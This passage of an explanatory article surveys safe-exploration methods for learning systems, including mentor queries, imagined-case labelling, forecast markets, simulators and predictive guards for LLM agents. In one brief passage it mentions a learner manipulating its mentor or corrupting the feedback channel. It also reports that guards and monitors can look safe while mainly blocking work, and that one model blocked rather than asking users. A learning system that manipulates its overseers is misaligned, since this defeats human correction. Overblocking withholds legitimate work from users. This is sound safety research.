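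They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect way of measuring how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has, and producing the list of candidate policies takes a lot of computation. It also learns only from the mentor's answers, so the mentor has to cover every kind of situation. They suggest that existing records could remove this need and greatly reduce the number of questions.

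### Learners that can surpass their mentor

A learner that only imitates cannot find out that dose 4 is better than the mentor's choice. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows how a learner can do better than its mentor by also learning from results. The learner can act or delegate to the mentor. When it delegates, it sees the mentor's action and the result.

Kosoy requires the mentor to be *sane*, meaning that it never takes an action that permanently lowers the reward still attainable, and that in every situation it takes the best long-run action with a probability greater than some fixed ε. A sane mentor can still perform badly, since even a mentor that chooses at random is sane if no action is dangerous.

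The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an environment and how the mentor behaves in it. It draws one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, as in Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses. If the mentor would never take the action under at least one of them, the action might be a trap, so the learner delegates to the mentor. It also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

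In the dosing example, suppose that dose 4 poisons people only in World A, and that a poisoning would close the clinic for good. The mentor knows which world it is in. In World A it always gives dose 2, and in World B it gives 5 per cent of patients dose 4 and the rest dose 2. The learner gives the two worlds equal probability and discards any hypothesis that falls below 1 per cent.

Whenever the learner draws World B, it would choose dose 4, but the mentor would never give that dose in World A, so the learner delegates the patient to the mentor. If World B is true, the mentor gives dose 4 after 20 delegated patients on average. This rules out World A, and the learner then gives dose 4 to everyone. Its patients recover 90 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the mentor's. If World A is true, the mentor keeps choosing dose 2. After 90 delegated patients, the probability of World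 B falls below 1 per cent, and the learner stops considering dose 4 without anyone having taken it.

Kosoy's bounds depend on how far ahead the learner looks. If later rewards are discounted so that the learner effectively looks h steps ahead, the bound on total regret grows like h^(3/4) and the bound on the number of delegations like h^(1/4). For a horizon of 10,000 steps, ignoring constants, the bounds are 1,000 for regret and 10 for delegations. But the constants matter, because both bounds also grow at least as fast as N^(3/2) for N hypotheses, so a list a hundred times as long makes them at least a thousand times weaker. The theorem also assumes that all hypotheses start with equal probability. A system that gave World B a starting probability of 1 per cent and discarded hypotheses below 2 per cent would discard World B before asking anyone about it.

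Cohen, Catt and Hutter's answer to the dangers of trying everything is an agent called *Mentee*, which works without a short list of hypotheses. It considers every computable environment and a range of policies the mentor might have. It leaves exploration to the mentor, and otherwise does what it expects to bring the most reward. Cohen and colleagues set the probability of handing over control at

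β = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · V(m, k)},

where m runs over all whole numbers from 1 and k from 0 to m − 1. V(m, k) is the amount of information that the agent, k steps ago, expected to gain from m steps under the mentor, and η sets how readily it asks. The weights 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to 1, so β is never more than 1. Including estimates from earlier steps makes it more likely that the mentor stays in control long enough to complete a behaviour of several steps.

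They prove that β goes to zero, because the agent starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, provided the agent doesn't look further and further ahead.

Mentee was tested in a simulated grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave a reward of 1 three times out of four, and each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that took 30 points from the agent in every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The result shows that a poor performer can be a good mentor if it knows the dangers. However, this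 mentor knew all of them, and the agent's list of possible mentor policies included the right one.

Mentee can still harm itself when it acts on its own. Cohen and colleagues guarantee only that it explores as safely as the mentor. Unlike Kosoy's learner, Mentee may take an action that the mentor would never take if it expects a high reward. For example, in World A, a Mentee that had fitted a straight line to the results at the safe doses would give patients dose 4.

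### Asking whether an action is safe

The mentor in these methods shows what it would do, but a learner can also ask directly about the action it is avoiding. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm that asks a person whether a given action is safe in a given situation and gets a yes or a no. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot that should not roll down the stairs or over electrical cords. The robot asks its questions between cleaning sessions, so the owner doesn't have to watch it work.

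SABRE starts with a set of candidate rules about which actions are safe in which situations, and with one policy known to be safe, such as not moving. Each answer from the mentor eliminates the rules that contradict it. SABRE permits an action only if it is safe under all the remaining rules. The situations in which those rules disagree about some action form the *region of disagreement*.

Suppose every candidate rule permits dose 4 up to some severity score and forbids it above that. A pharmacologist says the dose is safe for a patient who scores 0.2 and unsafe for one who scores 0.8. The system may then give dose 4 to patients who score 0.2 or less and must not give it to those who score 0.8 or more. It needs to ask only about patients in between. People find it easier to answer yes or no than to give a number, but numerical answers would narrow that range faster. If safety changes linearly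 with severity, two ratings of how safe the dose is could locate the cutoff.

A simpler algorithm could pursue reward and ask the mentor whenever it reached a doubtful situation, but Bennett and colleagues could not guarantee how quickly it would learn the rules. SABRE first uses permitted actions to seek out situations in the region of disagreement, then asks the mentor about them. It pursues reward only once that region is hard to reach.

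Bennett and colleagues prove that SABRE never takes an unsafe action and, with high probability, ends up close to the best safe policy. Making the permitted shortfall from that policy a hundred times smaller increases the number of practice episodes at least a hundredfold, but the number of questions grows only logarithmically. In a simulated task with 7,000 five-step episodes, SABRE queried the mentor about roughly 0.2 per cent of the situation-action pairs it met. It took no unsafe actions and finished with nearly the same reward as a standard algorithm that took many.

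The guarantee holds only if every answer is correct and the true safety rule is among the candidates. If a designer is so sure that dose 4 is deadly that every candidate rule forbids it, the candidates don't disagree about dose 4, so SABRE never asks about it. This is the same problem as giving World B a probability of zero. SABRE also asks only about situations it has already encountered, so it can't use judgements on imagined ones.

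### What an answer reveals about the avoided action

The four methods differ in what the mentor provides and in what the learner can do with it.

| Method | What the learner gets from the mentor | When it asks | What the guarantee requires of the mentor | Can it do better than the mentor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | The mentor's action | At random and in unfamiliar situations | A policy from a known set, with local generalization | The guarantee only brings it close |
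| Kosoy | The mentor's action and its result | When an action might be a trap | Never enters traps and sometimes takes the best action | Yes |
| Cohen and colleagues | The mentor's actions and their results | More often when it expects to learn more | A policy the agent considers possible | Yes, as in the grid |
| Bennett and colleagues | A yes or no about safety | When the candidate rules disagree | Correct answers | The mentor only judges safety |

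In the first method, the learner finds out which dose the mentor would give, but not what dose 4 would do. If the mentor answers "dose 2" for every patient, the learner matches the mentor perfectly and has no regret. In World B, it does no better than if it had never asked, and its estimate for dose 4 is as wrong as before.

The mentor's choice is evidence about dose 4 only if the mentor would choose differently in the two worlds and the learner knows this. Suppose the learner gives World B a probability of 1 per cent, and expects the mentor to use dose 4 for 5 per cent of patients in World B and for none in World A. Seeing the mentor choose dose 4 once would then show the learner that it was in World B, before anyone knew whether the patient had recovered. If the learner thought the mentor might also use dose 4 by mistake for 1 per cent of patients in World A, the same choice would raise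 the probability of World B only to about 5 per cent. The learner would then need to see the patient's result or more choices of dose 4.

A confident false belief can also make the learner ask less often. The information that Mentee expects to gain can't exceed the uncertainty in its beliefs. If it knows the mentor's policy in each world and is unsure only which world it is in, it has one bit to learn at even odds, but only 0.08 bits at 99 to 1 for World A. So the more firmly it believes that dose 4 is deadly, the less often it will ask the mentor, who could correct it. The random questions in Plaut and colleagues' method don't have this weakness, because their frequency doesn't depend on how sure the learner is.

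### When the mentor is wrong

A mentor who shares the system's false belief about dose 4 never gives it. In World B, this violates Kosoy's requirement that the mentor sometimes takes the best action, and it misleads the learner, which is worse than providing no evidence. Kosoy's learner in the earlier example started with even odds and expected a mentor in World B to give dose 4 now and then. After delegating 90 patients without seeing dose 4, it would discard World B, the true world, because it would mistake the mentor's prejudice against the dose for knowledge.

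*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on a related setting, treats this case mathematically. It first assumes a mentor who knows the environment, and then one who only has beliefs about it. If the learner considers those beliefs well calibrated, it does as well as possible according to them, which may be far from the best it could do in the real world. The essay argues that nobody can expect more, because when worlds are indistinguishable, as A and B are, people's existing knowledge limits what any learner can guarantee.

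The essay also considers mentors whose answers stop being informative, for instance because the learner has manipulated them or someone has tampered with the connection. Its guarantee covers these cases only if the learner can avoid them for a long time without giving up much reward, and if the uncorrupted mentor avoids them as strongly as if they led to the worst possible outcome. The essay calls this much too strong an assumption in general.

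A mentor may also fail to recognise a new danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if a system proposed one. They therefore let the mentor act instead of only vetoing the agent's choices, although they consider a veto better where the mentor can spot the risk. A pharmacologist who has never seen dose 4 might honestly tell SABRE that it is safe. A physician in the same position would probably keep prescribing dose 2, which protects patients in World A even if nobody understands why.

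A learner that matches its mentor's policy will be dangerous if that policy is dangerous. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to build the system.

Asking several mentors makes a shared error less likely. In the early 1970s most cardiologists would have told a system not to give beta-blockers to patients with heart failure, but Waagstein would have disagreed. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent with several mentors. It hands over control to a mentor when its own prospects look bad, and at random times it follows a randomly chosen mentor for a while. Over T steps, it learns to compete with the best mentor that it follows often enough, except in a number of steps that grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), or about 10,000 of the first million steps.

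In World B, such an agent would learn that dose 4 works from a single mentor who prescribes it. In World A, the agent would learn just as reliably that this mentor is wrong, but only after the mentor had poisoned some patients. A hospital that wants to avoid this has to ask the dissenting doctor for reasons before letting them treat anyone. Waagstein could have pointed to the stress hormones in the rat hearts. A doctor who opposes dose 4 should also be able to name evidence. If that doctor is relying on the same untested assumption that the designers built into the system, the doctor's agreement with the designers adds nothing to the case against the dose.

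## Using hypothetical cases, forecasts and simulation

A doctor who has never given dose 4 can still read a patient's chart and tell whether a drug is poisoning the patient. A learner can use this ability by making up a case and asking a person to judge it. It can also ask forecasters what the dose would do, or try the dose on a simulated patient. No real patient takes dose 4 in any of these methods, so each method needs an assumption to replace the missing trial.

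### Judging imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, presented ReQueST, an algorithm for a learner that knows neither how its environment works nor which situations are unsafe. It has four steps:

1. From recorded behaviour, it learns a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next situation from the current one and the action.
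2. It uses this model to make up sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. It trains several neural networks to predict the labels. Together they form the *reward model*. It then returns to the second step, until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
4. It plans by simulating actions in the dynamics model and choosing those with the highest predicted reward.

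Most sequences made up at random would teach the learner little. ReQueST therefore looks for sequences on which the networks disagree, sequences that differ from earlier ones, and those with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. The highest expose mistakes that an agent would exploit, and the lowest provide examples of danger. To find a sequence τ, the algorithm maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ),

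where J measures how well the sequence serves one of these purposes and p is its probability under the dynamics model. A large λ keeps the sequences realistic. With λ = 0, the algorithm can ask about situations that would hardly ever occur.

In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal without entering a trap. A program that knew the right labels stood in for the person. During training the agent started far from the trap, so two comparison methods, which used labels only for places the agent had visited, learned nothing about it. When the researchers moved the start close to the trap, agents trained by those methods entered it 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe position even though its agent had never visited one, and the agent avoided the trap every time.

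The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers had written the rules of movement into the dynamics model, so ReQueST only had to learn where the trap was. The simulated person had that information.

For dose 4, however, doctors would label a poisoning as unsafe and a recovery as good in both World A and World B. The worlds differ in which outcome follows the dose, and ReQueST relies on its dynamics model to predict that. ReQueST could therefore correct a system that mistook a harmless discolouration of the urine for kidney damage, but not one that was wrong about which doses damage the kidneys. Reddy and colleagues add that people may be unable to judge some long tasks at all, and give a sequence of drug treatments as one example.

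Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, 2022) repeated the exercise with real people. The agent had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off the edge, using only the view from a camera on its body. Twenty contractors explored the platform for a total of 160 hours, and the researchers trained the dynamics model on recordings of this exploration. A contractor then spent ten hours watching simulated clips and drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing.

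The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard learner ate all three, but only after falling off the edge more than 900 times. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the platform, and all of these happened when contractors slipped while exploring. When the researchers trained a new agent without the recordings that contained falls, it was about as safe as the first.

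That result is encouraging, because the dynamics model was trained without any examples of the harm. But it depended on warning signs. The contractors were told to mark the agent down as soon as it got close to the edge, so it learned to turn back early. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers have no such border region, as when a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor. A drug that becomes toxic abruptly has no border region either.

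Rahtz and colleagues had also hoped to show that an agent was safe by running it in the learned simulation first, but their model was too inaccurate, and in long runs the scene sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours. Training on imagined experience has since become common. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes later systems that learn many different control tasks this way, and others in which a language model predicts the effects of an agent's actions. In several of these, a model that applies written safety rules does the judging that contractors did for Rahtz and colleagues.

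ReQueST depends on two assumptions: that people recognise danger when they see it, and that the imagined case shows what would really happen. A hospital can test the first by showing doctors the early part of real past cases, including some in which a related drug later proved toxic, and counting how many of the toxic cases the doctors mark as unsafe. If they miss most of them, their labels for imagined patients on dose 4 are of little use.

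### Paying for forecasts

Forecasters can supply what ReQueST's labels lack, a judgement about which outcome would follow the dose. To get honest answers, a hospital might pay them by a *scoring rule*, which sets the payment from the forecast and the result. A rule is *strictly proper* if forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting exactly what they believe, and less with any other report. One such rule is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. Someone who knows that 68 per cent of patients recover on dose 2, and says so, has an expected score of

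0.68 × ln 0.68 + 0.32 × ln 0.32 = −0.63.

The scoring rule no longer reliably rewards honest forecasts once the forecasts decide what happens. Suppose a hospital in World A had no records and gave whichever of doses 2 and 4 had the better forecast. An honest forecaster would give 0.68 for dose 2 and 0.10 for dose 4, so the hospital would choose dose 2 and the expected score would be −0.63. If the forecaster instead gave 0.05 for dose 2, the hospital would choose dose 4, for which the forecast of 0.10 is correct and the expected score is −0.33. The false forecast gets patients poisoned, but it improves the forecaster's expected score because the outcome at dose 4 is easier to predict.

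In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) recounts a similar example from Othman and Sandholm, who identified the problem in 2010. They proved that if there is a single forecaster and the decision maker simply takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent the problem.

A hospital with records for dose 2 would not believe a forecast of 0.05 for that dose, but it can't check a forecast for dose 4 without giving dose 4. Suppose the hospital pays the forecaster 1 minus the squared error of the dose 4 forecast, but only if it gives that dose. In World A, an honest forecast of 0.10 earns nothing because the hospital keeps to dose 2. A forecast of 0.70 persuades the hospital to switch, and the forecaster's expected payment is 1 − (0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.7²) = 0.55.

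In a *decision market*, experts take turns revising a shared forecast for each action and earn money for improving it. Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that such a market can make an honest report the single best one for an expert only if every action has some chance of being taken.

The proof is another indistinguishability argument. Suppose the hospital is certain not to give dose 4, and two experts agree about dose 2 but disagree about dose 4. Only results at dose 2 can affect their pay, and they expect the same results there, so any given report has the same expected pay for both. Honesty is the first expert's only best choice if their honest report has higher expected pay than every other report, including the second expert's. But then the second expert would do better by copying the first, so the market can't make honesty the only best choice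 for both.

If every action has some chance of being taken, Chen and colleagues restore the incentive by dividing each score by the probability of the action taken. If the hospital gives dose 4 with probability 1/1,000, it can check a forecast about that dose in only one case in a thousand, but the forecast then counts a thousand times as much. The two factors cancel, as in inverse probability weighting. The hospital might now owe an expert 100,000 dollars for a forecast that could have earned 100 dollars if the action were certain. Chen and colleagues prove that the hospital's largest possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

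The decision maker must also act on the lottery's result. If the hospital draws one dose for its next thousand patients, in World A there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 580 recoveries. Hudson doubts that people can commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) objects that the lottery makes decision makers choose actions they expect to be worse. Using the market to evaluate a dangerous action therefore still requires some chance of taking it.

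Later proposals avoid the lottery by asking the expert for less information. In one from Oesterheld and Conitzer, which Hudson describes, the expert chooses the action and earns a share of the resulting benefit. An expert who knew that World B was true would choose dose 4, because a share of 0.90 is larger than a share of 0.68. But the hospital gets no reliable numbers for the other doses. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), when the decision depends on reports, a decision maker can get an honest value only for the recommended action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) similarly finds that scoring rules can never strictly reward honesty about actions that nobody takes.

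Hudson's own proposal makes forecasters compete by scoring each one on their accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. An easily predicted outcome helps all of them equally, so nobody gains by steering the hospital towards it. The hospital believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best.

Suppose two forecasters know that World B is true, and one of them says 0.10 for dose 4. The other can honestly say 0.90, and the hospital then gives the dose. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest forecaster has an expected score of −0.33 and the other −2.08, so the honest one expects to gain 1.76 and the other expects to lose the same amount. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and gets honest forecasts for it, without using a lottery. Forecasters have no reason to lie about the other actions, but they also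 have little reason to forecast them carefully.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the truth. If both believe in World A when World B is true, they both say 0.10, neither can profit from the other's mistake, and the hospital stays with dose 2. If World A is true and one forecaster wrongly believes in World B, the hospital trusts the more favourable forecast and gives dose 4. The forecaster loses money, but only after patients have had the dose. A forecaster with an outside interest, such as shares in the company that makes the drug, might accept the loss. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) presents scoring rules for experts who care which decision is made.

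*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that doesn't use the outcome. It pays most forecasters according to how well they agree with a later forecaster who has more information. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that this produces honest reports only if everyone started from the same beliefs before receiving their private information. Forecasters who all started out believing that dose 4 is deadly would meet that condition, but without new information they would go on agreeing.

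There is also little evidence from practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market that correctly predicted 75 per cent of the results when scientists repeated earlier studies. The studies took too long, so the organisers paid traders based on final prices, but the traders had expected payment based on the real results.

A hospital using any of these schemes assumes that somebody already knows what dose 4 does and will reveal it if paid. It can test forecasters on questions it can settle. Someone who says 0.10 for dose 4 might expect heart tissue in a dish to die at the concentration the dose would produce, while someone who says 0.90 might expect it to survive. A laboratory can check this, and an ordinary scoring rule works because the forecasts don't affect the result. If the people most confident about dose 4 do badly on such questions, their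 forecasts for the dose deserve less weight.

### Letting a simulator stand in for the patient

A simulator can combine many such findings and compute what they imply for a whole course of treatment. Before using one for dose 4, a hospital should check it against patients whose records weren't used to build it. The simulator should reproduce the recovery rates at doses 0, 1 and 2 for mild and severe patients separately, along with intermediate measurements such as the drug's concentration in the blood. It should also stay accurate over a full course, because an error on the first day carries over into every later day.

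Failing these tests is good reason to distrust the simulator, but passing them is only weak evidence that it is right about dose 4. Simulators built on the earlier quadratic and toxic-threshold formulas would both reproduce the recovery rates at the safe doses, yet predict recovery rates of 78 and 10 per cent at dose 4.

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) reports a case in which a test like this misled the researchers. They were building a model that software agents could use to predict an action's direct and indirect effects. An earlier version of the work had reported 36 times fewer safety violations with this model than with a standard neural network. When the researchers re-examined the results, they found that the model had learned no causal connections between variables in any run. To pass the test, the model only had to predict that setting a variable to a value gives it that value. The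 standard network failed because the unsafe values all lay outside the range of the training data and it couldn't extrapolate. The better score was therefore no evidence that the model could predict indirect effects.

Using the simulator in place of a trial assumes that the mechanisms it models still operate at dose 4, and that no others start. The hospital can test this assumption with drugs whose toxic doses are known, by giving the simulator's builders only the safe-dose results for each drug and asking them to predict what happened at higher doses. If the simulator misses the toxicity of several drugs, nobody should trust it on dose 4. Even if it gets all 20 of 20 drugs right, it might still miss up to 14 per cent of such cases, at 95 per cent confidence, and that figure holds only if the new drug resembles the others.

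### Language-model agents that predict before they act

Agents that operate computers face the same problem when they delete files, send messages or make payments. *R-WoM* (2025) notes that many of their actions are irreversible or hard to undo, which rules out trial and error. Researchers therefore have a language model predict the result of each candidate action before the agent acts.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether this makes agents safer. Four models performed digital office work and simulated household tasks under three conditions: without predictions, with predictions they could request and ignore, and with a guard that checked actions and blocked those it predicted to be unsafe. The table gives a safety score out of 100 for the digital tasks, and the percentage of household tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety.

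| Model | Digital: none | Optional | Enforced | Household: none | Optional | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

The guard raised the safety score of every model on digital tasks, but on household tasks it clearly helped only one. With the guard, the models also processed about six times as much text on digital tasks and about three times as much on household tasks. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since GPT-5.6-Terra's result on household tasks fell by 5.5 points when predictions were available, even though it never requested one.

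Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models' predictions against recorded runs. Models with fairly high overall accuracy still missed many of the risky steps, which can happen whenever harm is rare. If 5 actions in 100 are harmful, a model that labels every action safe is 95 per cent accurate but detects none of the harmful ones. Several models also got much worse at spotting risks beyond the immediate action, which matters because delayed harm is the main reason for looking ahead.

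In a further test, the researchers replaced the predictions with irrelevant text. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score on digital tasks rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. When they inverted the predictions, safety rose to 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done breaks few rules, so a high safety score doesn't show that the predictions were right. Anyone who credits a guard's predictions for its safety record can run the same test, because a record that survives nonsense predictions has another cause.

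A correct prediction can also leave out what matters. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to install a software update. The model correctly predicts that the installation will succeed, but its prediction omits that the update comes from an unverified source. Human judges found 86.1 per cent of 3,000 predictions from ten models plausible.

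Hu and colleagues then asked models to choose between carrying out an action, asking the user about it and blocking it. One model carried out only about 2 of 2,400 actions that it should have blocked or asked about. It blocked almost everything that deserved blocking, but it recognised none of the cases in which it should have asked the user, who could have cleared up the doubt.

Using a language model to predict the results of an untried action assumes that what it learned from descriptions of other actions applies to that one. Designers can check this by counting how many known harms the model predicts one step ahead, two steps ahead, and so on. This check won't reveal false alarms in use, because when the guard blocks an action, there is no result to show whether the action would have been safe.

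In software, unlike in medicine, designers can run blocked actions in a copy of the system and count how often the predicted harm occurs. Zhao and colleagues used such a copy, called a *sandbox*, to check actions before the agent took them. With this check, Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.7 for safety, no better than with ordinary predictions, because checking one action at a time didn't prevent violations later in the task. The copy also has to contain whatever the harm depends on. For example, deleting a file looks harmless if the sandbox doesn't include the program that needs it.
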